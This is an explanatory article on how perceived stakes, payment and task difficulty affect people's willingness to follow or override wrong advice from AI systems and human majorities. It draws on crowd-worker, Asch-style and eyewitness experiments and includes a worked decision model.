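# How perceived real-world stakes change people's willingness to follow automated advice

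## What following automated advice means and what counts as a stake

Banks, hospitals and online platforms use automated systems that propose an answer for a person to accept, change or reject. This is called human review when nothing takes effect until the person decides, and much of its value depends on the person catching the system's mistakes. Researchers have asked whether people catch more mistakes when they believe the decision has greater consequences, mostly in experiments where online participants do small tasks for pay. In one such task, a worker might see a photograph of what she knows is a dog, with the label "cat" from an AI system under it, and have to submit an answer.

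Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ran four studies with 1,445 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. Substantial percentages of them followed wrong AI recommendations on image-classification tasks that they could do perfectly without help, though they did so less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. In an earlier conference paper, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, they reported that participants followed wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks, across three studies with 1,085 participants.

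### Counting who followed what

If a worker would label an image "dog" on her own but submits "cat" because an automated adviser proposed it, she has conformed. If she submits "dog" anyway, she has overridden the recommendation. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Conformity and overreliance overlap but are not the same. A worker who mistakes a blurry dog for a cat, then sees the adviser's label "cat" and submits it, has followed wrong advice without conforming, because she would have given that answer alone.

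The invented counts below are for one worker who labels 100 photographs, each with two possible labels.

| Worker's own answer | AI recommendation | Photographs | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer differs from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The AI was wrong on 20 photographs and the worker followed it on 14 of them, so her overreliance is 14/20, or 70%. It was right on 80 and she rejected it on 4, so her underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. In total she rejected its advice on 10 of the 100 photographs, an override rate of 10%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two other common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the system's, here 90%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the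 person switched to the system's answer, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. The agreement fraction is a poor measure of the advice's influence, because 70 of this worker's 90 matches would have occurred without the advice.

Her overreliance figure has a similar flaw. In 10 of the 14 cases she would have been wrong anyway. Two narrower measures leave those cases out:

Relative AI reliance = cases followed ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 16/20 = 80%

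Relative self-reliance = cases kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 6/10 = 60%

Higher is better on both. The missing 40% in the second is the worker's rate of conformity to wrong advice in the strict sense.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted ten under the broad definitions, ten under the relative measures and two under a third scheme, which classifies cases by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The broad definition counts all ten photographs in the bottom row of the table as overreliance, while the relative measures leave them out of the calculation. Two published rates of "overreliance" may therefore describe different behaviour. The choice of measure can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Johnson (2026),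 in *Raising the Stakes*, compared a low-stakes group with a raised-stakes group on both kinds of measure. The difference was significant for overreliance but narrowly missed the usual threshold for relative self-reliance (p = 0.054).

### Seeing the advice at once, or answering first

To fill in the first column of the table, an experimenter has to know what the worker would have answered alone. In one common design, the participant sees the task and the recommendation together and gives a single answer. This resembles the situation of a reviewer whose screen opens with the recommendation already filled in, but the experimenter never learns what each participant would have answered alone. The other design asks for the participant's own answer first, then shows the advice and allows a revision. Raees and Papangelis found the answer-first design in 20 of their 22 studies and the all-at-once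 design in four, with some papers using both.

Asking participants to answer before they see the advice gives richer data, but it may also change their behaviour by making them work on the problem first. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that push people to think before they accept advice, among the few interventions that improved reliance. A rate from an answer-first experiment may therefore make reviewers who see the recommendation straight away look better at using advice than they are. Johnson partly avoided this problem by having participants judge a whole set of images without the AI, then judge the same images in a different order with it. Pilot studies suggested that participants did not notice the repeats.

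Experimenters can also use tasks so easy that practically everyone gets the answer right alone. They can then infer each participant's unaided answer without asking for it, and a wrong answer that matches the AI's almost certainly results from its advice. Liel and Zalmanson (2020), in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, chose simple perceptual judgments, on which an algorithm's mistakes are relatively easy to see.

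When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far people move their estimates toward the advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had people estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, see advice and estimate again. The "weight on advice" is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the second estimate covers. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 gives it a weight of one half. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, used a related index, which divides the reduction in distance from the advice by the sum of the distances before and after. A participant who starts three points away and ends one point away scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), which is also one half. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a high score doesn't show whether the advice was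 worth following.

### Two reasons for going along

The classic experiment on why people give answers they can see are wrong involved no machine. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one unsuspecting student in a group whose other members had secret instructions, and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all named the same wrong line. People matching such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students under pressure accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never yielded. Interviews afterwards showed that some of the most yielding students had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". This is informational influence, which means following others because one thinks they are probably right. Others went along so as "not to spoil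 your results", or to hide what they took to be a deficiency in themselves. This is normative pressure, which means following others because disagreeing is uncomfortable or seems illegitimate. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard objected that most investigators had failed to distinguish between kinds of social influence. *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* restates their definitions of normative influence as a pull towards meeting another's positive expectations, and of informational influence as accepting what another tells us as evidence about reality.

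Informational influence carries over easily to AI advice, since people may reasonably think that a system knows better. Normative pressure is harder to explain, because software cannot be offended by disagreement. Liel and Zalmanson propose that the pressure comes from the legitimacy that workplaces and society grant to algorithms. They measured it as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the overreliance. This evidence is only suggestive, since people may also feel uncomfortable because they have begun to doubt their own eyes, as some of Asch's students did. When a single person contradicted them, Asch's subjects erred only 3.6% of the time, whereas the crowd workers followed a single AI system into error more often than that. The tasks and settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but an algorithm's label seems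 to carry more weight than one stranger's opinion.

### What can be at stake

Stakes are what the decider or anyone else could gain or lose depending on whether the decision is right. Experiments on "high stakes" have varied at least four different things, which may not all have the same effect.

The easiest stake to arrange is money for the person making the decision. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's (1955) line-judging experiment in Bern and offered about half of their subjects one Swiss franc for every correct answer. The payment gives subjects a personal reason to be accurate, but the lengths of the lines still don't matter to anyone else.

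Harm to others is harder to create in an experiment because participants cannot be allowed to injure anyone, so experimenters usually describe the harm in a story. Johnson's participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, while the other read that the disease was mild and its treatment low-risk.

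A participant can understand such a story and still think that her answers will not be used. Perceived impact is how strongly a person believes that her decision will have consequences outside the task, such as a company using her labels. Those consequences need not involve harm or pay. Labels for a shopping site, for example, may have a real use and endanger nobody. Because perceived impact is a belief, experimenters cannot simply assign it. They use a manipulation check, which is a question or other measure, to test whether the experiment changed that belief as intended.

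People may also have to answer for a decision to a supervisor, a patient or an audience, who will see it and may ask for reasons. Asch's students had no money at risk and harmed nobody by misjudging a line, but they had to state their judgments aloud in front of the group. Answerability fits the definition of a stake only loosely, because the unpleasant consequence may come from disagreeing rather than from being wrong. For example, a reviewer who must justify every override in writing, but not approvals, has a reason to approve even when she suspects an error.

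Many studies change several of these at once. In Johnson's low-stakes group, participants expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group expected £4.50, with the threshold at 90%, and also read the story of the deadly disease and saw a warning on the screen. The design cannot show whether a difference between the groups came from the larger sum, the stricter target, the imagined patients or the warning. This combination may be similar to a hospital, where money, harm and accountability occur together, but it makes the result hard to apply to a setting with only one of them.

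The effect of stakes is also hard to separate from that of difficulty, because high-stakes decisions are often difficult. Bogert and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice on harder pictures, and that the extra weight they gave to an algorithm over a crowd of 5,000 people also grew with difficulty. People would therefore give more weight to advice on a hard medical case than on an easy labelling job even if the stakes made no difference.

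### When less conformity is an improvement

The worker in the table got 82 answers right, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI. Suppose a warning about serious consequences halves her conformity to both right and wrong advice. She now accepts the AI's answer in only 2 of the 10 cases where she was right and it was wrong, down from 4. A study that looked only at wrong advice would report this as a success. But she also accepts the AI's answer in only 8 of the 20 cases where it would have corrected her, down from 16. Her score drops to 76, below the AI's score of 80. If the warning had halved only her conformity to wrong advice, she would have scored 84.

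If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a fall in conformity helps only when

(cases where the person is right and the AI wrong) × (fall in the share followed there)

is larger than

(cases where the person is wrong and the AI right) × (fall in the share followed there).

In the first scenario, the two sides are 10 × 0.2 = 2 and 20 × 0.4 = 8. The better the system is relative to its reviewer, the more selective the reviewer's extra scepticism has to be. General distrust is not selective enough, and it makes results worse when it takes the form of algorithm aversion, a preference for another person's judgment or one's own over an algorithm known to perform better.

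The same arithmetic can make a rise in conformity look like better judgment. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall rate rose, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

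If people never get a task wrong alone, they lose no correct answers by rejecting advice, so any fall in conformity is a gain. That is nearly true of Asch's lines and the photograph of the dog. But a radiologist looking at a faint shadow will sometimes be wrong when the system is right. If she overrides the system more often because the patient's life is at risk, she may lose more correct diagnoses than she gains. An experiment that shows people only wrong advice on easy images cannot detect that loss.

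## Experiments in which importance lowered conformity to wrong answers

The best evidence that importance makes people resist wrong advice comes from two teams who worked decades apart. In the 1990s, three psychologists gave students wrong answers from other students. Later, the information systems researchers Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson gave crowd workers wrong answers that seemed to come from an AI. Participants in both teams' experiments could see the right answer for themselves, and they conformed less when the task seemed important. The psychologists also tried a hard version of their task, on which students conformed more when it seemed important.

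### Crowd workers and wrong labels from an AI

In experiments reported in 2020, Liel and Zalmanson gave misleading advice on simple perceptual judgments to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers believed that an AI had calculated the advice. It was highly persuasive, even compared with advice presented as coming from a crowd. Liel and Zalmanson called these results initial. They also looked at ways to reduce conformity.

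In their 2023 paper, Liel and Zalmanson found that workers were more likely to conform to an algorithm's recommendations than to identical ones from humans. The difference must therefore have come from what workers believed about the source. This also counts against the idea that workers were only saving effort, since copying a person's label is as quick as copying a machine's. It doesn't rule the idea out, because a hurried worker may think the machine's label is safer to copy. A separate team, Paolo Riva, Nicolas Aureli and Federica Silvestrini, also compared conformity to a human and to an AI, and PsyPost reported their result under the title *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*.

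The rates in the 2023 paper, 8.8% to 26.5%, are shares of tasks, not workers. A rate of about 25% could mean that a quarter of the workers followed every wrong label, or that every worker followed one in four. Some of Asch's students never yielded, and others yielded often. If a few people do most of the conforming, a manager of reviewers can find them by slipping in test cases with known answers, but replacing individual reviewers won't help much if everyone conforms now and then.

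Inattention might explain the errors of the workers in the 2025 article, but inability can't, because they could label the images perfectly alone. A worker who accepts each label without looking at the photograph will follow every wrong one. Without the labels, she has to look at each photograph to answer, so she will get them all right. Earlier researchers had already suggested that people rely too much on advice because they want to save attention.

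The evidence for normative pressure, the explanation that Liel and Zalmanson favour, is that discomfort at disagreeing "partially mediated" the overreliance. A mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that runs through some measured middle step and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of the advice on discomfort × effect of discomfort on following)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong AI labels raise the share of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and raise discomfort by 2 points on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point of discomfort goes with 4 more percentage points of wrong answers. Then discomfort accounts for 2 × 4 = 8 of the 20 percentage points, and other factors account for the remaining 12. Mediation is partial when both parts are above zero. The 12 points could come from workers who trusted the AI's judgment over their own and from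 workers who barely looked. Discomfort may not have caused the other 8, because experimenters can randomize who gets wrong advice but not who feels uncomfortable. The link between discomfort and following is therefore a correlation, and workers who have just given in to the AI may report discomfort partly to explain to themselves why they did.

Liel also lists a 2024 conference paper with Zalmanson on the mechanisms behind the effect, *Between Formal Authority and Authority of Competence*. A manager has formal authority because of their position, while an expert has authority of competence because they know more. These correspond roughly to normative pressure and informational influence.

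In the abstracts of their 2023 and 2025 papers, Liel and Zalmanson report that conformity fell when perceived impact was high, but they give no effect size. They also don't specify there whether they told some workers that the labels mattered, asked workers how much they thought the labels mattered, or did both. The phrase "high (versus low)" impact in the 2025 abstract suggests two assigned groups, but it could also describe a comparison between workers who gave high and low ratings.

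If workers were randomly assigned to hear that their labels mattered, then something in that message caused the fall in conformity. If they only reported their beliefs, something else could have caused it. Conscientious people may be more inclined both to think that their work matters and to look carefully at a photograph. If so, persuading a careless worker that the labels matter might change nothing. The range of rates in the 2023 paper doesn't help to estimate the size of the effect, because it spans three studies and there is no basis for treating the top figure as the low-impact rate and the bottom one as the high-impact rate.

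The 2023 and 2025 papers also shouldn't count as two separate confirmations. They share a main title with Liel's doctoral dissertation and appear to be stages of one project, so the 1,445 workers in the 2025 paper may well include the 1,085 in the 2023 paper. Confirmation from another laboratory would add more than the larger number of workers does.

Even without a size, the direction of the effect is evidence of why workers conformed. A worker who believes that the AI sees better than she does has no reason to override it when the stakes rise, and may have more reason to follow it. A worker who hasn't looked at the photograph, or who has noticed the mistake but doesn't want to make a fuss, does have a reason to change her behavior when they rise. If the message caused the fall in conformity, at least some of the conforming workers were probably of these last two kinds. The result can't be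 used to distinguish between them, because looking more carefully and being more willing to disagree would both reduce wrong answers.

### The eyewitness experiment

An obvious criticism of Asch's line experiment is that participants had no reason to care about the lines. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, instead used an eyewitness task that they could present as important or unimportant. According to Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016), each participant worked alongside two confederates, who posed as fellow students but followed the experimenters' instructions. The three saw a photograph of one person and then a "line-up" photograph of four people that included the same person, perhaps in different clothes. They identified that person by calling out a number from 1 to 4. On the critical trials, both confederates answered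 first and gave the same wrong answer, and the conformity score was the number of these trials on which the participant repeated it.

The experimenters changed the difficulty by changing the viewing time. In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

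The experimenters told the high-importance group that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate participants would receive $20. They told the other group that it was only a pilot study and that the decisions were not that important. In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, a review of how witnesses influence each other's memories, Wright, Memon and colleagues add that the high-importance group expected police and courts to use the results.

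In Franzen and Mader's summary of the experiment, which had 90 participants, people given the easy task at low importance conformed about as often as Asch's students had. High importance cut that rate by about half, to 15%. But on the hard task, participants repeated the confederates' wrong answer more often when accuracy mattered. They had barely seen the face, so they had good reason to think the others might be right.

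Wright and colleagues explain the easy-task result as a trade-off between the harm of a wrong answer and the awkwardness of disagreeing. Participants in the pilot-study group could mostly see which person was the culprit, but a wrong answer did no harm and a right one meant contradicting two people to their faces. Telling participants that the police would use the results made a wrong answer more serious but didn't change how awkward it was to disagree. On this account, importance changed what people were willing to say much more than what they believed.

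The high-importance group had at least three reasons to try harder, though. They could win money, they were taking a test of their own ability, and they thought the justice system would use the results. Only the last is perceived impact as Liel and Zalmanson use the term. Any one of the three, or all of them together, could have produced the halving.

The prize also made the task a contest, since by Franzen and Mader's account it went to the top 12% of participants. Copying the answers of two rivals cannot put anyone ahead of them, so participants had some reason to disagree that was unrelated to caring about the truth. That reason can't have been very strong, since the same prize came with more conformity on the hard task.

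Baron and colleagues' first study split 90 people across four conditions, with only 22 or 23 in each. Franzen and Mader suggest that these small numbers might explain why the effect differed between the easy and hard tasks. This doubt applies more to the drop in conformity on the easy task, which comes from that study alone, because a second study by Baron's team again found that higher incentives increased conformity on the hard task. The drop on the easy task is also the result that best matches what Liel and Zalmanson found among crowd workers.

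### Paying for right answers

Franzen and Mader later tested the easy-task result in Bern with more people and a simpler incentive. They put each of 210 students in a group with five confederates and had the group judge ten sets of lines aloud. The confederates gave a unanimous wrong answer on six of the ten. Every student received 20 Swiss francs for coming, and a randomly chosen half could earn up to 10 more, one for each right answer. This half was told nothing about courts or tests of ability, so the two halves differed only in the money offered.

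Students gave an average of 1.97 wrong answers on the six critical trials (33%) without the extra payment and 1.47 (25%) with it. The 8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test statistic that Franzen and Mader report implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1 to 16 percentage points. When they analyzed each critical trial separately, they found a significant difference on only two of the six.

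The paid students gave up an average of about one and a half francs each through their wrong answers on those trials. That is a small amount to pay to avoid disagreeing in front of five people, and Franzen and Mader ask whether larger payments would reduce conformity further or end it. Baron's team found a larger fall in conformity, of about 15 points, which is near the top of the Bern interval. The difference may be due to the extra reasons Baron's team gave participants, to chance, or to participants having to contradict two people instead of five.

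The Bern students' task was also slightly harder than the one Asch's experiment is famous for. Six of the ten sets contained lines that were close in length, and the error rate among unpaid students ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another. Almost nobody made a mistake when the group answered correctly, but hearing the right answer first helps. Franzen and Mader had no group that judged the lines alone, so some of the wrong answers could have come from students who were unsure. This is less of a concern with images that workers label perfectly without advice.

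Other experiments show why it was important to have a paid and an unpaid group in the same place. Bond and Smith's (1996) meta-analysis, which Franzen and Mader cite, found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications of Asch. Most replications of Asch have offered no reward for accuracy. The paid students in Bern conformed about as much as the average participant elsewhere, so anyone who compared them only with the earlier studies would have concluded that payment had no effect.

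Other researchers have paid people for accuracy under social influence, with mixed results. Fujita and Mori (2017) gave people in one room polarised glasses that showed them different lines on the same screen, so the majority sincerely gave wrong answers. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) asked each of 391 Mechanical Turk workers 60 trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer to every question. The table compares their results, as Franzen and Mader report them, with those of the two experiments above.

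| Experiment | Task | Payment for accuracy | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues, easy | Line-up, long viewing time | $20 for the top 12%, with other appeals to importance | Fell by about half, to 15% |
| Baron and colleagues, hard | Line-up, very short viewing time | The same | Rose |
| Franzen and Mader | Lines | One franc per right answer | Fell from 33% to 25% |
| Fujita and Mori | Lines | Individual reward, compared with a group reward | Disappeared |
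| Bhanot and Williamson | Trivia questions | $0, $1, $2 or $3, varied at random by question | Rose |

Franzen and Mader write that their finding casts doubt on earlier results, which they say mostly show that incentives increase conformity. The results in the table seem to conflict less than this implies. Conformity fell in the three experiments where people could see the answer, and it rose in the two where they often had reason to doubt themselves. If people stand to win $3 on a trivia question they can't answer, it makes sense for them to go with the popular choice, which may well be right. The Fujita and Mori result deserves little weight, since only ten people faced a majority while working for an individual reward, and some participants may have noticed the trick with the glasses.

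Two more experiments in Franzen and Mader's review fit this pattern less neatly. Andersson and colleagues found that individual incentives reduced the effect of conformity on predictions of stock prices, even though stock prices are hard to predict. Bazazi and colleagues found that individual rewards increased conformity on an estimation task, compared with rewards that depended on the group. Difficulty is probably not the only factor that determines whether importance raises or lowers conformity.

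### What easy tasks with wrong advice leave untested

The crowd workers answered on a screen, whereas the students in the eyewitness and Bern experiments had to speak in front of other people. Importance lowered conformity in both settings, which suggests that it does more than help people overcome embarrassment. In memory experiments that Wright and colleagues review, even participants who answered in secret conformed a great deal to what another witness had said.

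A crowd worker may also be thinking about the employer who supplied the AI's labels. She could reasonably suspect that the employer will compare her answers with the AI's and hold any difference against her. Telling her that the labels have a real use might then lower conformity by suggesting that the employer wants correct labels rather than agreement with the AI. If so, the same message would have less effect in a workplace where managers visibly reward agreement.

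The advisers in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a system that an organisation would keep using. The majorities in Asch's experiment and in Bern were wrong on most trials. A reviewer at a bank might approve 200 sound recommendations before she meets a bad one, and by then she has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. A reminder that the decisions matter could keep her checking, or its effect could wear off by the second week. Short experiments with frequent, obvious errors can't show which would happen, because the errors give participants reason to stay alert.

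These experiments also don't cover decisions that have no visibly right answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some of the 165 participants formed a control group that answered without any influence. Before answering, the others heard answers from six confederates on a video call, from a synthetic voice, or from the same voice with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning added. Participants took the voice for an autonomous AI, but a hidden confederate was playing recordings. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the source's answer went against the usual view.

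The researchers measured conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. The gap between the two AI conditions was large by the usual standards (Cohen's d = 0.80, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations). Even a one-sentence moral argument from a robotic voice gives people a reason they might find persuasive, unlike a wrong label on a clear photograph, which people can see is wrong.

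Many reviewers make decisions that are more like the dilemmas than the photographs. A moderator deciding whether a post is abusive, or a caseworker deciding whether a family needs a visit, can't find the answer just by looking more closely. Venerina and colleagues did not vary how important the answers seemed, so their experiment does not show whether higher stakes would make these reviewers keep their own view or rely more on the machine's reasons.

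## Why higher stakes can push either way

When Baron and colleagues made their line-up task seem important, students conformed less on the easy version and more on the hard one. A single rule for deciding whether to follow advice can produce both results. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a published theory.

### A model of one disagreement

Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on a question with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance that the person is right, given that they disagree, and q = 1 − p the chance that the AI is right. Let S be the stake, defined as what the person gains by submitting the right answer instead of the wrong one. Let k be the person's discomfort at disagreeing with the AI minus their reluctance to give up their own answer. Apart from any concern about being right, a positive k inclines the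 person to give in and a negative k inclines them to hold out.

Following the AI brings an expected gain of qS, and overriding it brings pS. The person therefore follows when

(q − p)S + k > 0

Raising the stakes increases the first term but doesn't change k. This means k can determine a person's choice when little is at stake, but when the stakes are high she chooses whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right.

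We can calculate p, the probability that the person is right when she and the AI disagree, by assuming that their errors are independent. On an easy task, she is right 98% of the time alone, and the AI is right 80% of the time. She is right and the AI wrong in 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%, so p is 19.6/21.2, or about 0.92. On a hard task, she is right only 60% of the time, while the AI is still right 80% of the time. The two figures become 12% and 32%, and p falls to 12/44, or about 0.27.

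The table gives the value of (q − p)S + k for two kinds of people. A person follows the AI when this value is positive.

| Task | k | Low stake (S = 1) | High stake (S = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.15, follows | −7.5, overrides |
| Easy | −1 | −1.8, overrides | −9.5, overrides |
| Hard | 1 | 1.5, follows | 5.5, follows |
| Hard | −1 | −0.5, overrides | 3.5, follows |

The higher stake changes behaviour in two of the four rows. The person who dislikes disagreeing stops following on the easy task, and the person who dislikes backing down starts following on the hard one. A group with equal numbers of both kinds would go from 50% conformity to none on the easy task, and from 50% to 100% on the hard one. Real groups change less sharply, but Baron and colleagues found changes in the same directions. This match is weak support for the model, because the values of k were chosen to produce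 a reversal in both tasks.

The assumption that the person and the AI make errors independently is probably false. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many laboratory studies use simulated advisers with preset accuracy, whereas the decisions of real AI systems correlate to some degree with human ones. Suppose that on the hard task both are wrong in 15% of cases, instead of the 8% that independence implies. If their separate accuracies stay the same, the person alone is right in 5% of cases and the AI alone in 25%, which lowers p, the person's chance of being right when they disagree, from 0.27 to 0.17. Shared errors make disagreements rarer and more lopsided, but when there are two possible answers, the side with the higher accuracy is still more likely to be right in a disagreement.

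### Deciding whether to check

The model starts at the point where the person has an answer of her own. A crowd worker who copies the AI's label without looking at the photograph never gets that far. For her, the first decision is whether looking is worth the effort, and it is when

accuracy gained × S > cost of checking

On the easy task, looking for mistakes raises the worker's accuracy from the AI's 80% to her own 98%, a gain of 0.18. If the effort of looking is equivalent to losing one point, looking is worthwhile once S passes about 5.6. But a worker with k = 1 who has already noticed a mistake will correct it once S passes about 1.2. At a stake of 3, she would correct any mistake she happened to see but have no good reason to look for one. On the hard task, replacing the AI's answer with her own would lower her accuracy to 60%, so no stake makes that worthwhile. She would need a way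 of checking that raises her accuracy above 80%.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used behavioural economics to develop this kind of reasoning into a framework. A person can either rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's answer. People weigh the costs of each strategy, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as pay or professional accomplishment, and choose the one that seems to offer the best balance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that much of this weighing is subconscious. The framework implies that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, rather than the nearly unavoidable bias that earlier accounts described. One of their everyday examples is that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to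 an important email from their boss.

The framework also offers a reason why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking 340 online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its proposed path, so a wrong suggestion appeared as a line running through a wall. Without the highlighting, people followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting made no detectable difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest ones, where tracing a route unaided takes longest.

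The framework predicts that overreliance falls as the reward for a correct answer rises, and a separate bonus experiment by the same team supported this. The follow-or-override model, in which a higher stake can also increase following, is compatible with that result because the effect depends on the task. A maze stays on the screen, and someone who works at it long enough will usually find the exit. In the pilot studies, people working alone were 83.5% accurate, slightly better than the AI. Students in the hard eyewitness task had barely seen the face and could not recall it by trying harder, so a larger reward gave them more reason to rely on someone else's answer.

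A reviewer's interests can also differ from everyone else's. It may be sensible for a worker to copy labels from a system that is right 80% of the time if she earns the same few cents either way. The company's losses affect her S only through perceived impact, so a decision with grave consequences can have a very low S for the person making it.

### Misjudged accuracy and anxiety

People also have to estimate the chance p, and they can get it wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time on the hard task but thinks she is right 90% of the time will put p at about 0.69 instead of 0.27. Raising the stakes then makes her hold on to her own answer more firmly, although the AI is probably right. She can make the opposite mistake on the easy task. If she thinks the AI is right 99% of the time, she will put p at only about 0.33 when they disagree. She may then distrust what she can plainly see, especially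 when the decision matters more.

People seem to sense when a task is hard. In Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiments, participants were slower, less confident and less accurate on the harder pictures, which fits the greater weight they gave advice there. They were worse at allowing for their own ability. In the second experiment, the more accurate participants gave algorithmic advice about as much weight as the less accurate did, although they needed it less. So people may judge fairly well how p changes from one case to the next but misjudge its overall level.

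Anxiety could change p itself. If worry about a serious decision lowered the person's accuracy on the easy task from 98% to 85%, p would fall from 0.92 to about 0.59, and with k = 1 the stake would have to reach nearly 6 before she overrode the AI. If her accuracy fell to 75%, below the AI's, she would do better to follow it. In the model, anxiety can therefore make an easy task hard. Anxiety might also raise k by making disagreement more unpleasant. Both effects are consistent with the arithmetic, but they would need their own experiments.

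### Telling evidence from social pull

In the model, (q − p)S roughly represents informational influence and k roughly represents normative pressure, so only normative pressure should fade as the stakes rise.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure the two separately. Sixty people recruited online played an assistant physician and chose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis in 52 invented cases. Each case gave them one symptom and the opinions of one to three human or AI clinicians. Participants knew that the symptom and each clinician were right 66.7% of the time, so someone who cared only about the evidence would give the symptom and each opinion equal weight.

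The researchers then estimated how much weight participants actually gave to each source:

log odds of a diagnosis = bias + sum of (weight × evidence)

A symptom or opinion that is right two times in three adds ln 2 to the log odds of a diagnosis when it supports that diagnosis, and subtracts ln 2 when it supports the other. A rational participant would give every source a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human clinicians and 0.87 for AI clinicians. If the symptom suggests appendicitis and two AI clinicians disagree, the rational probability of appendicitis is 33%. The estimated weights give about 44%, leaving out a small bias toward one of the diagnoses.

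Zhong and colleagues interpret the gap between 1.00 and 0.87 as stronger normative influence from humans. The difference was clearest when the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants chose the symptom 69% of the time when one human supported it and two AIs opposed it, compared with 57% when one AI supported it and two humans opposed it. When all the evidence pointed the same way, whether the clinicians were human or AI made no difference.

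"Normative" here means any extra weight a source gets beyond its stated accuracy. Nobody asked the participants whether they felt uncomfortable about disagreeing, and they had no real clinician to offend. They may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. If so, the gap belongs in (q − p)S and would matter more as the stakes rose, whereas a social pull would belong in k and matter less. Varying the payment could help separate the two explanations, but every correct diagnosis earned the same 2 pence, with another 3 pence for a well-judged confidence rating.

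Participants' answers were far from blind deference to a machine, but the high weight they put on the symptom is ambiguous in the same way. They may have overestimated the accuracy of their own information, or they may have been reluctant to let others overrule it.

The team also concluded that human and AI advisers had comparable informational influence, but their test could rule out only a large difference. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who met a social robot with a wrong solution to a maths problem, cites earlier work with a similar pattern. In that work, normative influence came mostly from humans, while computers, robots and humans had about the same informational influence.

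In a second study, Zhong and colleagues told 50 participants how accurate each source was, which varied from case to case, and set three advisers of one kind against one of the other. The preference for humans disappeared. Participants gave both kinds of adviser a weight of 0.30 and the symptom a weight of 0.72. They took some account of accuracy, following the majority about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate. But even when one diagnosis had a 99% probability, they chose it in only 68% of cases. People who have that much trouble turning figures into a judgment may not have a clear enough idea of p for higher stakes to affect their choices.

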